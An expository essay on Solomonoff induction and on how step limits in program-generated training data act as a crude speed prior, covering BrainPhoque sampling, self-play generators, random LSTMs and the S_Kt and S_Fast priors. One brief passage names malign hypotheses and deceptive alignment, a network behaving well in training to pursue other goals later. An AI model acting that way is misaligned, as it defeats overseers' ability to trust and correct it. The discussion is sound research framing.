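# Step limits in program-generated training data as an implicit speed prior

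## Programs as hypotheses in sequence prediction

Solomonoff induction, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is a method for predicting sequences. It treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts with the programs that still fit. No computer can carry it out exactly. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried to approximate it by training neural networks to predict the output of large numbers of random programs. Some programs run forever, so the team stopped each one after a fixed number of steps. The training data therefore left out anything a slow program would have printed after that point.

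The cutoff is there for practical reasons, but it also restricts the training data to sequences from programs that produce their output quickly. This raises the questions of whether the predictor learns to favor fast explanations and whether that makes it safer. Both questions depend on what it means for a predictor to favor one kind of program over another, which Solomonoff's theory defines exactly.

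### Machines and programs

A bit is a 0 or a 1, and a string is a finite row of bits, such as 0110. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol per step according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine. Given a description of the other machine followed by that machine's input, it prints what the other machine would have printed. Ordinary programming languages are universal in this sense. The simulation takes extra time, but Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, assume a machine on which the slowdown is at most polynomial.

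Monotone machines are convenient for prediction. A monotone machine reads its program from one tape and writes its output on another, moving only forward on both. It also has work tapes, on which it can move freely in either direction. It cannot change a bit once it has written it, so reading more of the program can extend the output but never revise it. A program for a string is exactly the input the machine has read when it writes the last bit of that string.

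### The universal prior

Fix a universal monotone machine U and write ℓ(p) for the length of a program p in bits. The universal prior gives a string x the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x. A three-bit program contributes 1/8, and a twenty-bit program contributes about one millionth. The halving per bit looks arbitrary until one fills the program tape by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the tape begins with one particular program of ℓ bits is exactly 2^(-ℓ), so M(x) is the probability that the machine, running on coin flips, prints something that starts with x.

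The Kolmogorov complexity of x, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits. The shortest program contributes one term to the sum M(x), so M(x) is at least 2^(-K(x)). Often that program and a few others of similar length contribute most of the total.

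Prediction works by conditioning on the string x seen so far. The next bit is a with probability M(xa)/M(x), which is the weight of the programs that print x and then a, divided by the weight of all the programs that print x.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 8/64 | 01010101… |
| B | 5 bits | 2/64 | 01100110… |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 01011111… |

After the string 01, programs A, B and C all still fit, with a combined weight of 11/64. A and C, which predict 0 next, hold 9/64 of that, so the predicted probability of 0 is 9/11, or about 82%. If the next bit is 0, B is ruled out. A and C agree on the fourth bit but differ on the fifth, where the predicted probability of 0 is 8/9. If the fifth bit is 1, A is ruled out too, and C, which had 1/11 of the weight after 01, has all of it.

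Each program in the table is a hypothesis that explains the observed bits and determines the ones that follow. Running time does not affect the calculation. Program C would have weight 1/64 even if it needed a billion steps to print its fifth bit.

A fourth program D, also six bits long, prints 01 and then computes forever without printing again. Adding it raises the weight of 01 to 12/64, but the weights of 010 and 011 still add up to only 11/64. A function is a semimeasure if the continuations of a string may weigh less than the string itself, and an ordinary probability measure if they always add up exactly and the empty string has weight 1. M is a semimeasure because some programs behave like D. Dividing by the sum of the continuations' weights, instead of by the weight of 01, brings the prediction for 0 from 9/12 back to 9/11. Grau-Moya and colleagues use this normalised version as their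 training target, partly because a network's output probabilities add up to one anyway.

The universal prior also depends on the choice of U. One universal machine can simulate another after a fixed preamble, so program lengths on the two machines differ by at most a constant and weights by at most a constant factor. This invariance theorem is easy to overstate, because a constant of a few hundred bits means a factor with about a hundred digits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that for any two universal priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

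### How much error the universal prior allows

So far each hypothesis has printed one definite sequence. Random sources fit in as well. Take a coin that lands on 1 in 70% of tosses. A program for a run of such tosses has two parts: a short description of the bias, and then raw random bits that the machine converts into tosses with that bias. Write μ for any source that a computer can describe in this way, and K(μ) for the length of its shortest description. Solomonoff's convergence bound is

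$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim\mu} \sum_{a} \big(M(a\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2$$

The left side is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next bit, averaged over what μ might have produced so far and summed over the infinite sequence. The right side is finite, about 693 for a source with a 1,000-bit description, so M's predictions must approach the true probabilities as the sequence continues.

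In the proof, coin flips put the K(μ) bits that describe μ on the tape with probability 2^(-K(μ)), after which further flips make the machine print samples from μ. So M(x) is at least 2^(-K(μ)) times μ(x) for every string x. Taking logarithms shows that M's total log-loss on x (the sum, over its bits, of minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the bit that occurred) exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits. The last step uses a standard inequality, also used in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026), that bounds expected squared error by ln 2 times expected excess log-loss in bits.

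The constant in the theorem varies between sources because conventions for M and for counting the error differ, but this doesn't affect anything below. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds a fixed term to the right side, and *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* has half of K(μ) ln 2 there.

When the source is a single fixed sequence, the bound limits the number of mistakes. M incurs more than one bit of log-loss each time it gives the correct bit a probability below one half, and its total log-loss is at most about K(μ) bits. The number of mistakes is therefore at most on the order of the complexity of the sequence. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also gives this result.

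The toy machine gives a small example of this. The weights of A, B and C are rescaled to 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11, and error is the probability the predictor assigns to the wrong bit. If A generates the sequence, the errors at the third and fifth bits add up to 0.29, within a limit of ln(11/8), or 0.32. If C generates it, they add up to 1.07, within a limit of ln 11, or 2.40.

The bound depends on the length of the source's description but not on its speed, so it is the same for a source that takes a trillion steps per bit as for a quick one of equal length. It also limits the total error without determining when the errors occur. C departs from A at the fifth bit, but a slightly longer program could do so at the billionth.

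### Why no computer can run it

Computing M(x) requires knowing which programs eventually print x. Running a program settles this if it does print x. If it has gone a billion steps without printing anything, no general method can determine whether it will ever print again. Longer runs can only add programs to the sum, so the estimate approaches M(x) from below, but there is no way to tell how much weight is still missing. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such rising estimates, and the ratio can rise or fall as the runs get longer.

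No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, so any predictor that people can actually run, including a trained network, fails on at least one. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument for this. If a computable predictor eventually learned every computable sequence, we could build a sequence by running it at each position and writing down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, so the predictor should eventually learn it. But by construction, the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it does not learn the sequence.

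Sterkenburg argues that finite versions of M lose the one property that recommended M, and that with a suitable choice of machine and limits, any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it. That seems right, and it is a reason not to read much into the phrase "approximates Solomonoff induction". A finite version's behavior depends on its particular prior, so the thing to study is the prior that a given cutoff produces.

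### How training data become a prior

A neural network has no list of programs and no weights of the form 2^(-ℓ). It gets a prior all the same, from the way its training data arise. Suppose each training sequence comes about in two stages: pick a source ν with probability w_ν, then draw a sequence from that source. Over many repetitions the sequences follow the mixture

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

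Train a predictor ρ on them to minimise log-loss. Its expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss}(\rho) = H(\xi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

The entropy H(ξ) is the unpredictability of the data, and no predictor can reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ρ is from ξ and is zero only when the two agree, so the best predictor is ξ itself. Conditioning ξ on a prefix reweights the sources by how well they fit that prefix, which is Bayes' rule with w as the prior.

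Suppose the toy machine's programs A, B and C are sampled with probabilities 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11, and a network is trained to predict their outputs. Of the sequences that begin with 01, nine in eleven continue with 0. If the network gives 0 a probability of 9/11 at that point, its average loss is 0.68 bits, compared with 1 bit for a probability of one half and 1.22 bits for an overconfident 99%. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, therefore pushes the prediction towards 9/11, the same figure that conditioning gave, even though the network is trained only on the programs' outputs. The probabilities used to sample the programs determine the prior.

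Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) set out this reading of log-loss training in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. Experiments support it where the exact Bayesian answer is available for comparison. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested networks on simple prediction and betting tasks. The networks behaved like the exact Bayesian solution, and their internal states corresponded to its running counts.

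*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) studies a harder case, a coin whose bias jumps at unknown moments. According to a review by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, the networks' total loss over 256 tosses came within roughly 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) of the exact algorithm's. In all these tests, the network's weights stayed frozen during prediction, and it adapted to each new sequence through its activations, the temporary values it computes as it processes the sequence.

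The network matches ξ only if it can represent ξ and training finds that solution. Neither requirement is met perfectly in practice. The same review cites Falck and colleagues, who found that large language models systematically violate a condition that Bayesian predictors must satisfy on certain kinds of data.

Li and Teng showed that if a network's loss exceeds the minimum by η bits, its extra squared error, averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weight, is at most η ln 2, which is harmless. For a single source of weight w, however, the extra error can be of the order of η/w. If η is 0.01 bits and the source turns up once in a million training sequences, the extra error can run into the thousands, whereas an exact Bayesian predictor's total squared error is at most ln(1,000,000), or about 14. In their construction, the network predicts badly after a prefix that hardly ever occurs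 in training. This adds almost nothing to its average loss, but the network predicts badly every time on a source that always produces that prefix. Under a length-weighted prior, most sources are rare. Treating the network as a Bayesian predictor is therefore reliable for most of the training distribution but weak for any single complicated program.

With that qualification, a network trained on the outputs of random programs approaches the universal prior, and one trained on programs stopped after s steps approaches the step-limited prior, the distribution that results when any output after step s is missing. One safety worry is that a program in such a prior may contain simulated agents that predict well until a wrong prediction serves their goals, which makes the program a malign hypothesis. The other is that the trained network itself might behave well in training in order to pursue different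 goals later, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

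## How training data are made from programs with a step limit

Sampling from the universal prior M means running a universal machine on coin flips. Grau-Moya and colleagues identify three obstacles: there are infinitely many programs, some of them loop forever, and some outputs never end. They therefore limit each sampled program to L bits, s steps and n output symbols.

Even without an explicit step limit, people who sample programs are always sampling from a time-limited machine because, as Bloem notes in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), they eventually run out of patience.

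### The step-limited prior

Let Uˢ(p) be what the machine U has printed after running program p for s steps. The limited version of M gives a string x of at most n symbols the weight

$$M_{s,L,n}(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L,\;U^s(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

and gives longer strings no weight. Each program keeps the weight it has in M. What changes is the list of programs that count towards x. A program that prints the last symbol of x at step s counts in full, and one that prints it a step later doesn't count at all.

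On the toy machine from the previous section, suppose that A and B print quickly but that C, after printing 0101, needs 1,500 steps to compute its fifth bit. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the string 0101 still has a weight of 9/64, because A and C both print it in time, but the weight of 01011 drops from 1/64 to zero. C still contributes to the weight of the first four bits, and after that it behaves like D, which printed 01 and then computed forever.

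Training data made this way are statistically consistent. Among J sampled outputs, the fraction that begin with x approaches M_{s,L,n}(x) as J grows. Raising s, L or n can only add programs to the sum, so M_{s,L,n}(x) rises towards M(x) as the limits increase. The data will therefore approach M if all three limits go to infinity during sampling, with the j-th program given s(j) steps. A network trained on these data would also approach M under the earlier assumptions about what it can represent and what training finds, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call those assumptions unrealistic.

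The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the experiments used fixed limits. With fixed limits, more samples and larger networks bring the predictor closer to M_{s,L,n}, but they do not help it predict a symbol that a program prints at step s + 1.

### Drawing programs while they run

For the experiments, the team built a universal machine called BrainPhoque, a variant of a deliberately tiny programming language from 1993. Its memory is a ring of 200 cells, each holding a number from 0 to 16. All cells start at 0, and a pointer marks the current one. Two of the seven instructions move the pointer left or right, two raise or lower the current number by one (16 wraps around to 0), and one prints it. The other two are brackets that enclose a loop, which repeats until the current cell holds 0 when the machine reaches the opening bracket.

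BrainPhoque generates a program while running it. Whenever execution reaches the end of the program so far, the machine picks one of the seven instructions with equal probability, appends it and runs it. It adds nothing while repeating a loop already in the program. Writing a whole random program before running it works badly in a language with bracketed loops, because brackets may not match and execution may skip long blocks that never affect the output.

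The program `+[.]` raises a cell to 1 and then prints 1 forever. The machine draws these four instructions in a row with probability 1/7⁴, or one in 2,401. After drawing the closing bracket, the machine never reaches the end of the program again, so the program is complete. Each instruction counts as log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, instead of the one bit per symbol on a binary program tape.

The team set s to 1,000 steps and n to 256 symbols. BrainPhoque needs no separate limit on program length, because a run of 1,000 steps can't draw more than 1,000 instructions. The memory limit rarely matters, since a program runs out of fresh cells only if it moves to a new one at least every five steps or so.

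A program can fill all 256 positions within the step limit only if it averages fewer than four steps per symbol. `+[.]` takes three steps per pass and prints its 256th symbol at step 768. A ten-instruction loop that prints once per pass produces about 100 symbols before it reaches the limit, and a program that computes for 100 steps before each symbol produces ten. The data therefore include only short outputs from programs that compute for many steps between symbols.

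### What the network learns from a sequence cut short

Most neural networks, especially Transformers (the design behind today's large language models), train on sequences of a fixed length. A sequence that ends early needs filler, and how the filler is handled affects what the network learns.

In their main experiments Grau-Moya and colleagues filled the gap with arbitrary symbols and stopped adding up the loss at the sequence's real end. The filler then has no influence on training, and the prediction that minimises the loss is the normalised version of the step-limited prior:

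$$M^{\text{norm}}_{s,L,n}(a\mid x) = \frac{M_{s,L,n}(xa)}{\sum_b M_{s,L,n}(xb)}$$

In the toy example, sequences from A continue after 0101 with a 0, while sequences from C have ended and contribute nothing at that position. The network therefore learns to predict 0 with certainty, although the probability of a 1 under M is 1/9. Normalisation shifts the weight of a program that has reached the step limit to the programs that are still producing output.

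The paper's appendix describes two alternatives. One adds a padding symbol to the alphabet and trains the network to predict it wherever a sequence has ended. The network then learns the unnormalised prior, and after 0101 it gives the padding symbol a probability of 1/9. The authors advise against this when the step limit caused the ending, because real symbols might have followed under a higher limit, and the network would be learning to predict an end that depends on the choice of limit. They suggest truncating the loss in those cases only and keeping the padding symbol for sequences that ended for another reason. A program that is still running but has stopped printing is hard to classify, because it may be looping forever or about to print another symbol.

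The other alternative is to discard every sequence shorter than n. This needs no filler, but it makes the probability of a short string depend on n. If n is 5 in the toy example, C's output disappears from the data, which changes the prediction after 01 even though C printed its first four bits in time. On BrainPhoque, discarding short sequences would leave only programs that take fewer than four steps per symbol.

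The table shows each method applied to programs A to D. Program D stops printing after 01, so a network trained with the padding symbol gives that symbol a probability of 1/12 after 01.

| Training data | Probability of 0 after 01 | Prediction after 0101 |
|---|---|---|
| No step limit, normalised | 9/11 | 0 with 8/9, 1 with 1/9 |
| Loss stops at the sequence's end | 9/11 | 0 with certainty |
| Padding symbol after the end | 9/12 | 0 with 8/9, padding with 1/9 |
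| Short sequences discarded (n = 5) | 8/10 | 0 with certainty |

The advice about padding makes sense for a team that wants to approach M. But under the normalised loss, the network's output no longer reflects how much weight belongs to programs whose next symbol is missing, as it does with the padding symbol.

### The 2024 experiments

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five kinds of network: plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, recurrent networks with an added stack, recurrent networks with an added tape, and Transformers. Plain recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward, and LSTMs are a recurrent design with better control over that memory. The team trained each kind in three sizes, with three random initialisations per size. The networks were small even for 2024, and the largest Transformer had six layers and a width of 256. Training ran for 500,000 iterations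 on batches of 128 sequences, so each network processed 64 million sequences. The team scored the networks by regret, which is how much a network's log-loss exceeds that of a predictor given the true source.

The experiments started with two sources that are easier to check than a universal machine. In the first, the probability of each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits, and an algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian prediction. The largest Transformer matched this prediction, and the largest LSTM matched it or came close. The second source mixed 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, and the largest Transformer performed noticeably better on these than the other models.

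The exact loss of Solomonoff's predictor is not available for BrainPhoque, so the team compared the networks with an upper bound on it. To compute the bound, they took the program that generated each test sequence, deleted instructions that had no effect, and counted 2.8 bits for each remaining instruction. For the program `+[.]`, the bound is about 11 bits for the whole sequence. Every network's average loss was below the bound, and larger networks were generally further below it.

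The team regards this as a non-trivial result because the bound uses the generating program, which the networks never see. They also say the bound is loose. It counts only one program per output, whereas the prior includes every program that prints that output, and this language has many such duplicates (`>+[.]` prints the same 1s as `+[.]`, from the neighboring cell). Beating the bound shows that the networks learned a good deal of the structure in the data, but not how close they came to the step-limited prior.

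Most of that structure was also simple. Only about one in 5,000 sampled programs printed anything other than a regular pattern, so the average loss depends mostly on easy sequences. Regret rose with the length of the generating program, as expected, because longer programs are rarer in training and take more evidence to identify. The team broke the results down by program length but not by running time, although running time would have been more informative about the step limit.

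On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the Transformers' predictions deteriorated quickly after position 256, while the LSTMs' deteriorated least. The team also tested networks trained on program outputs on the two easier sources, the algorithmic tasks and the variable-memory sources. Transformers transferred best to the former and LSTMs to the latter, and both did better than uniform guessing. The paper describes the transfer as remarkable, but the gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small.

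### Choosing which programs to run

If only one program in 5,000 is interesting, most uniform samples are wasted. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that changing the sampling probabilities can preserve universality. Suppose the program's bits come from some computable distribution Q instead of a fair coin. If Q gives every finite program a positive probability, and the probability of any program prefix shrinks to zero as the prefix grows, the resulting prior is the universal prior of another universal machine. The proof uses arithmetic coding, a data compression method that can convert samples from Q into fair coin flips and back. Running U on samples from Q is therefore equivalent to running a different machine on coin flips.

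The team sampled programs uniformly, discarded those with uninteresting outputs, and fitted a simple model to the rest. The model samples each instruction based on the previous two and almost never generates pairs that cancel out, such as `+-`. Sampling from it raised the share of interesting programs from 0.02% to 2.5%, a reported 137-fold improvement. The team had not yet retrained the networks on the new programs, so this result does not directly measure any improvement in prediction.

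The new model also nearly doubles the chance that an instruction is a print, from 0.14 to 0.27, and lowers the chance of each loop bracket to about 0.07. Code without loops now needs about 950 steps to print 256 symbols, down from about 1,800, which was well over the limit. Although nobody selected for speed, selecting for interesting output seems to have favored programs that fit within the step limit.

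In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) let the program distribution change throughout training. Their system has two Transformers that start from random weights. The generator writes programs in a language much like BrainPhoque, and the learner trains on their outputs. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator for programs whose outputs would change the learner's parameters in the direction of its recent progress. A program that the learner has already mastered would hardly change them, and pure noise would change them in unrelated directions, so both receive little reward. A penalty keeps the generator close to uniform sampling of instructions, which favors short programs in the same way as weighting each program by 2^(−length).

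The machine in this system has a finite number of steps and finite memory, but neither limit is reported. The memory tape is circular, and each cell holds a number from 0 to 255. A run ends when the program finishes, uses up its steps or reaches the maximum output length. If the output is too short, the machine pads it with zeros. The models have a context of 4,096 tokens, one byte each. The learner's loss is averaged over "content tokens", which presumably excludes the padding. Unlike BrainPhoque programs, these programs can read random bytes, so one program can represent a distribution of outputs.

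As a comparison, the team trained other learners on programs from a fixed distribution, drawing instructions uniformly until an end symbol came up. The language was the same, so both methods could in principle produce the same programs. Loss on real data fell much more slowly with computing power under fixed sampling. For models with a million parameters, the team reports these losses in bits per byte, where uniform guessing costs 8:

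| Test data | Fixed sampling | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Arithmetic sequences | 7.94 | 0.22 |

Among 164 million programs drawn uniformly, 1,526 printed an arithmetic sequence that met the team's criteria, and none printed a Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic or cubic one. Self-play had produced all four missing families by round 512, after generating roughly half a million new programs. This difference helps explain why only the self-play learner became good at inferring tasks from examples in its context. With enough examples, it reversed strings and looked up pairs in a list almost perfectly, while the learner trained on fixed sampling showed little sign of learning in context.

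Every model had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the team used web text and DNA to choose training settings, though never to update the weights. Random grammars, a hand-designed source of nested structure, beat self-play on text and code. Still, these limitations do not easily explain the difference from fixed sampling. On the same machine, models learned either almost nothing about text or a fair amount, depending on the choice of programs.

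The formula for M_{s,L,n} describes fixed, length-weighted sampling, but in self-play a program's weight also depends on what the learner can currently use. Results about the formula therefore carry over to self-play only in part. The cutoff still carries over, because even the best generator can't supply symbols that the machine didn't print within the step limit. The same goes for the theorem about Q, which concerns programs that run without a limit.

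In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write and repeatedly revise one Python program that generates training data, instead of sampling programs at random. They scored each version by training a small network on its output and then fine-tuning that network on real text or code, and kept the version if the score didn't get worse. After ten rounds, networks trained on the resulting programs' output predicted as well as networks trained on hand-designed synthetic data, with 9% to 33% fewer fine-tuning steps. The training setup cuts outputs to 512 bytes for language and code, and to 1,024 for one of the planning tasks. Every candidate has to produce 2,000 streams of data before it is scored, so a very slow program would be impractical even without a formal step limit.

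### Generators with a fixed amount of work per symbol

Another way to avoid endless loops is to use programs that can't stall. Bloem generates data with LSTMs that have random weights. Each one reads a sequence of noise and writes a new sequence of 512 characters, doing the same amount of arithmetic for every character. Since every step produces output, no run times out. To get more computation into the data, Bloem passes the new sequence through more random LSTMs, one after another.

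Bloem proved that, for a given n, a chain of n passes gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the weight it has under a universal Turing machine run for n steps. A random LSTM has some small probability ε of computing exactly one step of that machine, so n passes reproduce n steps with a probability of about εⁿ, apart from two extra passes to load the input and read off the result. The fraction therefore shrinks exponentially as n grows. Long computations remain possible at every n but quickly become very rare, which is closer to a speed prior than to a cutoff.

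The actual program keeps a store of sequences, passes 138 at a time through a new random LSTM, and then replaces 40 of the 138 with fresh noise or constant sequences. At that rate, only about 3% of sequences survive ten passes.

Bloem trained Transformers on about 20 million such sequences and tested them, without further training, on Wikipedia, a German book and program code. The Transformers predicted all of these better than chance and better than a Markov model (which predicts from the last few characters) fitted to the same context. Larger Transformers did better. But the Markov model predicted better on most of the artificial test sets, and the Transformers failed at tasks as simple as repeating six random bits in reverse order. When Bloem fine-tuned one of the Transformers on real data, it converged about a million sequences sooner than one trained from scratch.

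Bloem also trained on outputs from Grau-Moya and colleagues' machine, with its limits on time, memory and program length raised by factors of 10, 50 and 250. The largest factor would raise the published step limit to 250,000. Random LSTMs were still the better source, even though the two took similar time per sample at a factor of 50. Bloem suggests that graphics processors fit more computation into the same time with an LSTM, or that the functions random LSTMs compute happen to suit natural text. Raising the step limit was evidently not enough to make random programs a good source for text, which agrees with Cowsik and colleagues' finding on fixed sampling.

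*Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) uses even simpler generators. Each training sequence comes from 8 to 32 numbers that update one another by random rules, once or twice per byte of output. Some numbers change only every few bytes, which produces patterns over long distances. The sequences range from about a thousand to about a million bytes, so they can be far longer than in the other systems, while the work per byte stays the same.

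| Generator | Time | Memory | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainPhoque programs | 1,000 steps in total | 200 cells, 17 values each | 256 symbols |
| Self-play programs | Fixed total, size not given | Circular tape, size not given, 256 values per cell | Fixed maximum, with a 4,096-token context |
| Random LSTMs | Fixed work per character in each pass | State of one small network, plus the previous pass's sequence | 512 characters |
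| Random update rules | One or two rounds of updates per byte | 8 to 32 numbers | 1,024 to 1,048,576 bytes |

The generators of this last kind of data do very little computation for each byte. A Transformer with 300 million parameters, trained on 150 billion bytes of this data, learned to predict real languages from context alone. After a million bytes of Wikipedia, its loss had fallen from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. It also compressed source code, proteins, music and speech better than standard compression programs.

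The binary digits of π were an exception. After a million digits, the model's loss was still one bit per digit, no better than chance. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich explain that the digits seen so far don't reveal the rule, but this depends on the prior. A short program prints the digits of π, so M would learn to predict them after a limited number of mistakes. Known methods for computing them need increasing time or memory for later digits, and a system of 32 numbers with a fixed number of updates per byte cannot provide either, so even a network that had learned this prior perfectly would probably do no better.

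## When a step limit acts as a speed prior

Step limits and speed priors both reduce the weight of slow programs, but a speed prior does so gradually as running time grows. Averaging over many different step limits gives a speed prior. A single fixed limit, like the 1,000 steps that Grau-Moya and colleagues used, has a cruder effect that depends on the position in the sequence and on small details of the machine.

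### Adding running time to length

Kolmogorov complexity measures a program only by its length. In 1984 Leonid Levin introduced a version that also counts running time. Apart from rounding, Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, define it as

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\big(\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x)\big)$$

where t(p,x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. The sum in brackets is the Kt cost of p. Doubling the running time adds one bit to it, so a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps costs 30 bits, the same as a 29-bit program that runs for two steps.

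Kt treats doubling a program's running time as equivalent to adding one bit to its length, because either change doubles the time needed to search for an unknown program. An extra bit doubles the number of candidates, and a doubled running time doubles the time each candidate must be given. A search that divides its time sensibly among the candidates finds a program with a Kt value of k after roughly 2^k steps.

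Lu and Oliveira illustrate Kt with prime numbers. A known algorithm finds an n-bit prime in about 2^(n/2) steps without using random numbers. The algorithm is a fixed program, and stating n takes only about log n bits, so nearly all of the prime's Kt value, about n/2 bits, comes from the running time. They contrast Kt with K^t, the length of the shortest program that prints x within a time limit fixed in advance. If that limit is n³ steps, the prime-finding program is too slow to count for large n, however short it is.

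Kt corresponds to a speed prior and K^t to a cutoff. Complexity theory also has a close relative of the step-limited prior, the time-bounded universal a priori probability. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) defines it over programs that print x and halt within t(|x|) steps, where |x| is the length of x. An important difference is that this time limit grows with the string, while program sampling uses one total limit for the whole sequence.

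### Two speed priors

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used Levin's exchange rate to build a prior. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), Schmidhuber objects that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. The prior also appears in Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, where it starts from the postulate that the total probability of all strings that the most efficient method of computing everything can't produce within t steps should be inversely proportional to t.

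That method, called FAST, works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits from the beginning, and a program of ℓ bits gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps. In phase 10, for example, a three-bit program gets 128 steps and a six-bit program gets 16. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives it half the weight:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

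The inner sum runs over the programs that print x in phase i. A program first prints x in the phase whose number is its Kt cost, rounded up, and prints it again in every later phase. Filan and colleagues add up these contributions and show that each program has a weight of about 2^(−2ℓ)/t. Length counts twice because a longer program gets a smaller share of each phase, so it first prints x in a later phase, and the inner sum also multiplies its weight by 2^(−ℓ).

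Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that counts length once:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

This is the universal prior with each program's weight divided by its running time, which makes the weight 2 to the minus the program's Kt value. Doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit of length.

The toy machine from earlier sections shows the difference. Suppose program A (three bits) prints a bit every three steps, so its fifth bit appears at step 15, while program C (six bits) prints its fifth bit at step 1,500. After 0101, A predicts a 0 and C predicts a 1.

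| Prior | Weight of A on 01010 | Weight of C on 01011 | Odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, no time penalty | 1/8 | 1/64 | 8 to 1 |
| S_Kt | 1/120 | 1/96,000 | 800 to 1 |
| S_Fast | 1/512 | 1/4,194,304 | 8,192 to 1 |
| Limit of 1,000 steps | 1/8 | 0 | C excluded |
| Limit of 2,000 steps | 1/8 | 1/64 | 8 to 1 |

Under S_Kt, A gains a factor of 100 because it is 100 times as fast. S_Fast adds roughly another factor of eight for C's three extra bits. The step limit either excludes C or makes no difference.

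### What a fixed limit does to the weights

The step-limited prior gives equal weight to programs of the same length that print x within the limit. With a limit of 1,000 steps, a program that prints x at step 10 counts as much as one that prints it at step 1,000, whereas S_Kt gives the faster program 100 times the weight. S_Kt gives nearly equal weight to programs of the same length that take 1,000 and 1,001 steps, but the limit keeps the first and drops the second.

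S_Kt nevertheless gives every string at least 1/s of the weight it has under a prior limited to s steps. Every program that counts under the limit runs for at most s steps, so dividing its weight by its running time leaves at least 1/s of it. For the published limit of 1,000 steps, the fraction is 1/1,000, a difference of at most about ten bits. There is no useful bound in the other direction, because S_Kt gives some weight to strings that no program can print within s steps, and the step-limited prior gives them none.

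Filan and colleagues justify the name "speed prior" by two properties, and they know of no distributions other than S_Fast and S_Kt that have both. One property, essentially Schmidhuber's postulate, is that the strings no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most a constant divided by t. For S_Kt, the constant is 1.

A fixed limit satisfies this condition, but only trivially. The total weight is zero beyond s steps and at most 1 below s, so it never exceeds s/t. The bound does not restrict the weight at running times below the limit, where it need not fall at all. Suppose the toy program B, like A, prints a bit every three steps. In 200 steps A and B print 66 bits each, and no other program on that machine prints the 67-bit strings they reach with their next bit. S_Kt gives those two strings a total weight of 0.0008, well under 1/200. With a limit of 1,000 steps they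 keep their full weight of 10/64, or 0.16.

The other property concerns long sequences. Suppose one program prints the first n symbols of a sequence within f(n) steps, for every n. Programs that take at least g(n) steps, where g(n)/f(n) grows without limit, must then contribute a vanishing share of the weight as n grows. S_Kt has this property because it divides each program's weight by its running time. The slow programs have a combined length-weight of at most 1, so after division they contribute at most 1/g(n). The fast program, of length ℓ, contributes at least 2^(−ℓ)/f(n). The ratio of the slow programs' contribution to the fast program's is therefore at most 2^ℓ f(n)/g(n), which goes to zero.

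A fixed limit fails here. A slow program and a fast one keep the same relative weight while both are within the limit, and once n is large enough, neither has any weight to compare.

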